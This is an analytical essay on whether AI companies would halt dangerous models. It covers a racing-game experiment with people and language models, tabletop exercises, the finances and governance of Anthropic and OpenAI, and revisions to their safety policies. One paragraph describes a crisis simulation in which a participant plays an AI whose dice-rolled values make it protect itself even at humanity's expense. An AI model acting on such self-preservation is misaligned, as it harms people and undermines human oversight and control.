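In each round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. SAFE moved a player forward 1 step, and UNSAFE 1.5 steps. Players also earned 1 point each if both chose SAFE and 2 each if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player got 2.4 points and the SAFE player got 0.6.

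A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

A player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose UNSAFE in half the rounds under a 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its points from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback. After each round, players saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

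### A nine-round race

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose SAFE tie and get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. If one of them always chooses UNSAFE instead, it wins by 13.5 steps to 9 and can earn 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points. But it has only a 10% chance of avoiding a setback and keeping those points, so its expected score is about 12, far below 59.

With a maximum risk of 10%, the same player has a 90% chance of keeping its points and expects about 109. UNSAFE now pays almost twice as much as SAFE. These are the expected points for a player who makes the same choice in all nine rounds:

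| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching its rival's choice, so players have a coordination problem like the one in the middle region of the pacing model.

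Players can also mix SAFE and UNSAFE moves, which makes it harder for both to stay SAFE. Against a rival who always chooses SAFE, a single UNSAFE move wins the race by half a step. At a maximum risk of 90%, one UNSAFE move in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player's expected score is (100 + 2.4 + 8) × 0.9 = 99.4 points.

The rules can even make it better to lose. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses UNSAFE, a player who chooses SAFE in the first round and UNSAFE afterwards finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. The winner's expected score is only 11.8. In this respect, the game is a poor model of AI development, where finishing second wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe caused by the winner.

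### What Domingos and Han predicted

In May 2024, Domingos and Han preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results.

The researchers predicted that people would choose SAFE more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose UNSAFE 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect, but players clearly didn't respond much to a change that cut the expected value of always choosing UNSAFE by three quarters.

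They also predicted that people's attitude to risk would influence how often they chose UNSAFE. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble people picked didn't predict how they played.

The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing the first results. These players chose UNSAFE 64% of the time. The differences from the other two groups were only just statistically significant (both p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons).

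That difference may not be due to the risk level, because the researchers ran the groups at different times and the mix of players changed. In the 10% group, 67 of 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. In a regression that controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

If company leaders behaved like these players, showing them that a model was more dangerous might do little to slow them down. But a game with a £2 prize is weak evidence of how they would behave. People who treat a 60% and a 90% chance of losing £2 much the same may respond very differently when the loss is large.

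### Patterns found afterwards

When their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory results are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because anyone who tries enough analyses will find some patterns by chance. The main regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 players, all from the second round on.

In the clearest pattern, players tended to choose UNSAFE after their rival had done so. The coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest regression, so a rival's UNSAFE move multiplied the odds of an UNSAFE reply by about 1.8 for a player who had just chosen SAFE and was at the average distance from its rival. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing UNSAFE to about 65%.

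Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks. After a round in which both players had chosen SAFE, a player one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing UNSAFE as a player who was level (coefficient per step of lead −0.296, p = 0.048).

This second result is fragile, and the study's title overstates the evidence. When the regression left out players' first-round choices, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). The estimates also imply that the coefficient became positive, at about +0.17, when a player had just chosen UNSAFE and its rival SAFE. In that case, players in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose UNSAFE again.

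Even the estimated response to rivals depends partly on the statistical method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards UNSAFE play, the coefficient for the rival's last move fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the one for race position was −0.286 (p = 0.064). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players took a lot of risks throughout. Domingos and Han also caution that their regressions show associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

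Still, it is quite plausible that people copied their rivals. Players do better in this game by matching an UNSAFE rival, and people often copy the other player's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. If companies do the same, both visible shortcuts and visible restraint could spread from one company to others. That supports the pacing model's idea that companies will hold back more readily when they can see their rivals doing so.

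The experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every player had a rival and competed for the same prize. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone or had less to gain from winning.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when AI models played the game. Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The team tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in two-player races and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, the average shares of UNSAFE choices were:

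| Player | UNSAFE choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose UNSAFE about as often as people did, but its choices seemed to depend much less on what its rival did. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each population's choices from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people barely changed their behaviour.

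People also didn't play as theory predicted. The researchers reconstructed an evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy strategies that earn more. In its main version, players choose UNSAFE 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People chose UNSAFE 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at those risk levels. Domingos and Han could fit the human results better only by making the simulated players much less sensitive to what they earned. This mismatch is a good reason not to treat the sharp cutoffs in formal models as predictions about real companies.

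The team also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races can't show whether having more developers makes a race more dangerous.

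Pham and colleagues warn against interpreting any of these choices as strategy, because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. They tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that wasn't among the seven, understood it. The model answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time.

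Qwen's choices also depended on details that should have made no difference. The researchers replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q and told the model different background stories about the race. Changing the story could change how the model played when P meant SAFE but had no effect when Q meant SAFE, although the game was the same in both cases.

These failures are weak evidence about far more capable models such as Claude Opus 5. But the comprehension test didn't include those models, so their results don't show that they understood the race.

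Instructions also had a large effect on how the models played. In some races, the researchers described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So if a company asked an AI model whether to delay a release, the answer might depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. The results are even less useful for predicting what human executives would decide.

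### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people take on roles and act out a scenario, usually with a facilitator. They can negotiate, make threats and break promises, which they can't do in a game with two buttons. The results are harder to measure because each group can take the story in a different direction.

In the exercise *Intelligence Rising*, people typically play in four teams that represent governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

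Axios reports that in these games, states that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to prevent the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. In the paired experiment, a player who is behind can try to catch up but can't stop the leader. If such attacks are a realistic possibility, a leading company might have to stop for reasons unrelated to its own safety tests.

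Facilitators who have watched dozens of games are well placed to notice moves that a formal model leaves out. Their experience is much weaker evidence of how often those moves would happen in reality, because the players know the war and the company are imaginary. It also gives little basis for estimating how often a real company would hold back an AI model after a bad test result.

Another exercise uses *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems help to build better ones and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen people, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The rolls made it an AI that would protect itself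 even at humanity's expense.

In this exercise, the scenario sets the speed of AI progress and dice rolls partly determine whether the AI is dangerous, so we can't use a bad ending to estimate how likely a real disaster is. The exercise may still be good practice for people who would have to make decisions in a crisis, because they have to say what they would do and others can respond.

Governments have tried similar exercises in which no one played a company. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting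 its own mistake.

The officials had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves and had to depend on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had not agreed on a threshold in advance. Both problems would slow a government that wanted to order an emergency stop. In the second half of the exercise, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single developer.

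### What the games leave out

The paired experiment's biggest omission is an option to stop, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues also lacks. A player who chooses SAFE still moves forward, and the race continues until chance ends it. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether companies would cancel a release or obey an order to shut a model down.

Players also see their exact risk. A company has to infer its risk from incomplete tests, and its managers can disagree about what the results mean. This uncertainty could make managers more careful than the players or give them an excuse to continue.

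Each player in the experiment decides alone, within two minutes. In a company, the chief executive may have to persuade a board, and staff who think a release is reckless can object, resign or speak publicly. The board and staff could make a stop more likely, but a board may care more about revenue than about the safety team's warnings, and employees who own shares lose money if the company falls behind.

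The game has no courts or regulators, and a player's reputation doesn't follow it into another race. A real company may hold a model back because it fears lawsuits, new rules or the loss of customers. These pressures would probably make companies more cautious than the players were, at least about harms that others could trace to them. The game also leaves out pressure from investors, which could make companies less cautious.

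Finally, a setback in the game takes money only from the player who took the risk, not from the rival or anyone outside the race. Some people who chose UNSAFE might have been more careful if a setback could harm strangers, while others might have taken just as many risks because most of the harm would fall on someone else. Researchers could test this by letting a setback also take money from bystanders.

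## Company finances and governance: what a stop costs and who can order one

Unlike the volunteers in the paired race, who played for £2 and answered to nobody, AI companies answer to boards, lenders and shareholders. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, so anyone can now read its accounts in detail. On 19 November it became the first company devoted to frontier AI to list on a stock exchange. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. Its figures therefore reach the public mostly through leaks.

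### Income and commitments

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but the company spent $12.65 billion, mostly on computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion.

About $72 billion of that loss came from accounting charges, mainly on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, it owes more on paper, but no cash leaves the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calculates from the same filing that operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in those six months, and that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The share sale then raised $81.3 billion. Google, Microsoft,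 Nvidia and other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this. Since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and the total nearly doubles if it includes contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Those additional contracts probably account for most of the gap between the $417 billion and the $895.4 billion of future spending in other reports. The firm commitments matter more for a decision to stop, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Its contracts with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December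 2026. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter.

OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue (its current pace extended over a full year) had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. It was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Its market value was about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has yet to issue. Neither company has another business to fund its AI work, whereas Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

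More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, and many of its largest customers can leave quickly because they have no long-term contract.

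### What a delay would cost

The 80% figure makes delay look more expensive than it is, because customers can keep paying for Anthropic's current model if the company holds back the next one. Anthropic would lose growth before it lost existing sales.

Revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, or about 13% a month. A rough estimate of what a delay would cost assumes that revenue would otherwise keep growing at that rate, and that the delay stops growth completely until the new model comes out. Starting from $16.8 billion in the third quarter, Anthropic would take in $24.4 billion in the next quarter without a delay and $21.5 billion if growth resumed a month late, a loss of about $2.8 billion. A six-month freeze would cost about $22 billion over the six months, or a sixth of the cash and investments Anthropic held in June.

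These figures are too high if customers would have bought more of the existing model anyway, and too low if many of them would have left for a competitor's better model. They also count lost revenue without subtracting what the company would save on computing when it sells less, although Anthropic has to pay for most of its machines regardless.

Acting on a danger costs a company much more once the model is on sale than before release. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. Withdrawing every model under six months old would put about $1 billion a week of that at risk, minus whatever customers then spent on older models.

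An AI company can apparently have a weaker product than its main rival for a few months without its income collapsing. thezvi describes Anthropic's third quarter as a rough patch in which people disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's growth fell from 145% to 45%, but its revenue still rose by about $5 billion. Other things may have contributed to the slowdown, including seasonal demand and the government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which began in June and lasted 18 days.

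Leads don't last long in any case. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and about five weeks later thezvi still considered it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had helped to prolong that lead by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and thezvi expected Anthropic to have an impressive fourth quarter partly because OpenAI had nothing comparable on sale. But if the lead changes every few months, a company that waits one month has a good chance of regaining it with its next release.

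A longer wait is worse because open-weight models also catch up. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. The Chinese company Moonshot already offers its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. After a four-month stop, a company's customers could download a model about as good as the one it sells. Many would probably stay for a while, since Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending on the developer platform Vercel in August, even though open models handled more than half of the text traffic there.

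Stopping alone and indefinitely would be harder to afford. At its third-quarter level, Anthropic's revenue would be $67 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, puts its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45–64 billion a year, and most of them are noncancelable. Even if revenue held steady, that would leave little for staff and other expenses. Revenue wouldn't hold steady for long in a market where the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic could try to rent its machines to someone else. If that failed, it would have to renegotiate its contracts or go bankrupt. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns that merely growing more slowly than expected could raise the risk of defaults under its financing agreements.

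Testing and monitoring cost much less than any of this. Anthropic spent over $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Monitoring everything it ran, at the 20% overhead of OpenAI's internal system, would have cost at least $1.5 billion, and monitoring only its research would have cost a fraction of that. Yet Anthropic devoted only about 6% of its AI research computing to safety in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Lack of money is a poor excuse for testing too little. But computing power spent on safety can't be used to make the next model, which is a real sacrifice when every company wants more chips than it can get.

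### What investors have heard, and how they reacted

Anthropic has warned its shareholders that pursuing its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this reduces shareholder value in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If Anthropic later holds back a profitable model, the warning will make it hard for investors to claim in court that the company hid this possibility from them.

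The same prospectus contains reasons to expect the opposite. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. It describes overlapping model releases as a normal part of its business. thezvi interprets the central business plan as having AI systems improve their successors, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company even if other companies don't, but it won't slow the growth of capabilities unless the rest of the industry does too. CBS News reports that Anthropic also concedes new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. Shareholders who read all this have accepted that the company might delay a particular model, but they have much less reason to expect a general slowdown.

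AI shares fell sharply when Amodei called for a general slowdown on 12 September and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article on the prospectus. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so the shares that fell were those of other companies, presumably including those that hoped to sell the two chips and data centres.

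Investors in Anthropic seem to have cared more about its growth than about its caution, and its 93 pages of risk factors evidently did not put them off. In early October, three weeks after Amodei's call, prospective buyers still thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in early November. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, even though the Nasdaq fell 2.3%.

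OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September, is closer to a real test, but the company has no share price that would show how investors reacted. In the following weeks it was still rushing to collect commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing, and it could tell them that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. However, a target valuation isn't a completed deal, and customers had little to react to because they had never used the withheld model. This is therefore only weak evidence that a short delay is commercially harmless, though it is better evidence that investors don't abandon a company as soon as it admits to a safety problem.

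### Who can order a stop at Anthropic

The chief executive of any AI company can stop a model without a vote, for example by cancelling its launch. Companies differ in whether anyone can force a stop that the chief executive opposes, and in whether anyone can punish the chief executive for ordering one.

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. The company has issued a single Class F share to a vehicle owned by its seven co-founders, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share gives the founders no claim on profits, and issuing more stock can't dilute its vote. It expires once the vehicle has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Until then, investors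 who object to a model's delay can sell their shares but can't replace the people who delayed it.

The *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) treats the founders' voting control as a reason for suspicion, because the public has to trust them to do the right thing. That control makes a costly stop easier, because shareholders who opposed it couldn't outvote the founders. But shareholders who thought Anthropic was being reckless couldn't outvote them either.

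Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things. The law therefore protects directors who stop a model, but it hardly compels them to do so, since Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not members of the public, sue over how directors strike the balance.

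Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body that could in principle compel a stop. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and hold a single Class T share that lets them elect a majority of the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

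The trust's majority may not hold in a serious dispute with the founders, because the trust can count on choosing only three of the seven directors. According to Boston 25 News, it elects three by itself, and ordinary shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most board seats, and that the company has used the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister.

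Anthropic's trustees help choose who runs the company, but they couldn't order it to halt the release of a model they considered dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could ask their directors to object and replace them if they refused, but the new directors would then have to win a fourth vote. This could take weeks, while a release takes minutes, so the trust would be nearly useless as an emergency stop.

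Trustees also need to be able to recognise a danger. The current four are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These people are independent and experienced, but they would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results. The trust's visible use of its power so far has been to appoint directors.

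Even the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the final say on how to interpret Anthropic's test results, works for the people whose launch would be delayed if the results were bad.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI gives an outside body a more direct power to stop a release. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. Under the terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model has met the company's own criteria. On safety and security matters, the for-profit's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance the two.

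The committee is only partly independent. Its chair at the time of the restructuring, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but most of the foundation's directors sat on both. The Los Angeles Times attributes the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI as a whole, so it is unclear whether the committee had to use its power or management acted first.

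OpenAI also provides the best-known case of a board using its full legal authority against a chief executive. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and a pending share sale that would have made many of them rich was in doubt. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dispute wasn't about stopping a particular model, so we can't infer from it how staff would respond to a clear safety finding. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have since asked for a way to slow down together, and some would presumably support a board that ordered a stop. But the episode shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to keep the company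 together afterwards.

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Its safety framework assigns the review of dangerous models to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, whose members are employees. The councils can recommend or approve a plan to address a risk, but their authority comes from Google's management, which can revoke it. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal status and ended the talks in 2021 without getting it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

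Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta. Under the company's safety framework, senior leaders decide what to do about a risky model after an internal review. Meta's Oversight Board has some independence, but it rules on posts and accounts and has no say over AI models. Power is similarly concentrated in Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

Google and Meta could afford a stop more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, since most of their income doesn't depend on selling the newest model. But neither has given anyone outside management a clear right to order one. At Meta, no shareholder could prevent Zuckerberg from halting a model or from releasing one against his safety team's advice.

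### Whether caution pays

Anthropic could pay for a delay of weeks or a few months out of cash, and its shareholders couldn't veto it. Some people argue that companies with this much at stake can't stop, and the figures above do support that for a company that stops alone with no end in sight. Between these two cases, leaders have a choice, and their incentives pull both ways. Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to keep going, although a founder who plans to spend the money on good causes may still want more of it. Thousands of employees have also become rich on paper.

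It is hard to tell whether customers reward caution. Anthropic's success with large businesses fits Amodei's argument that safety attracts customers, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Claude is good at writing code. The five customers that supply a quarter of its revenue could leave after a serious accident or because a rival has a better model. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor quoted by Boston 25 News, wonders whether American companies will reconsider their guardrails as they compete with open Chinese models that will answer almost anything.

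Liability can be large enough to matter. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the problem, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. By the rough estimate above, that would pay for a delay of about five months at Anthropic. But a company considering a release has to multiply such a sum by the chance of paying it. If a month's delay costs $2.8 billion and removes a 5% chance of an $18 billion settlement, it saves $900 million on average and isn't worth it commercially. The delay would have to remove a risk of about 16% to break even. Meta's case also took years to settle, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then.

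Insurers could make this pressure more immediate by charging careful companies less, as they do with factories and ships. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. An uninsured developer has to pay for accidents itself, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it also loses an outside party that would inspect its safety work and set its premiums accordingly. For the worst accidents, neither insurance nor the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company much more reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than everything it owns.

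## Written commitments: what companies promised and what they later changed

Investors, insurers and courts put only weak pressure on AI companies to be careful, so the companies' written promises matter a lot. These promises give employees, journalists and governments something specific to hold a company to, but they can't force it to stop, and the company can rewrite them. From 2023 to 2025, the leading developers published rules for halting dangerous models, and several have since weakened them.

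### From promises to test to promises to stop

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary pledges at the White House. Nine others joined them over the next year. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, and to protect model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The pledges applied only to models more powerful than the best available at the time. None covered what a company should do after a bad test result, so a company could have released a model that failed its tests without breaking its pledges.

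In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If safeguards couldn't keep a model's risks below the company's limits, the company would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all. But each company set its own limits, and the signatories didn't appoint anyone to check whether they kept their commitments.

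An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, packages of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months.

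Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Instead of relying on tests chosen in advance, Anthropic's staff would have to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. That makes sense when tests go out of date within months, but it leaves more to the company's judgement.

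In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

The early versions of Anthropic's policy already made exceptions for what rivals might do. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pushing AI development towards catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. A much broader exception, in a footnote to the 2024 version, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

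Anthropic made its main change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The two differ greatly at the highest threshold, where AI could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this level have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or modifying its models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

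### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

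The old policy was also awkward to apply because its trigger was binary, while the evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold is rarely so clear. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but the assessment was more subjective than the company liked.

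That difficulty is a good reason to write a better rule but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous needs to be more cautious. The timing also looks bad. Anthropic gave up the promise as its models were approaching a threshold that would have required more of the company, and it conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals took over, had "not yet arisen".

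Many critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the new policy, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader replied that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told them on over a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Almost all of these employees, the reader said, had described it as an explicit commitment for which outsiders should hold Anthropic accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the two versions for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

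Because of the footnote about rivals, Anthropic never promised to keep its safeguards whatever other developers did. On a legalistic reading, its case is therefore somewhat stronger than its critics allow. But few people who heard about the policy from employees would have known about the footnote, and Anthropic doesn't use this defence. In its new policy, the company describes the old one as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, which makes the old policy sound stricter than it was.

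The critics also worried about the effect on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. He reports that many observers now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

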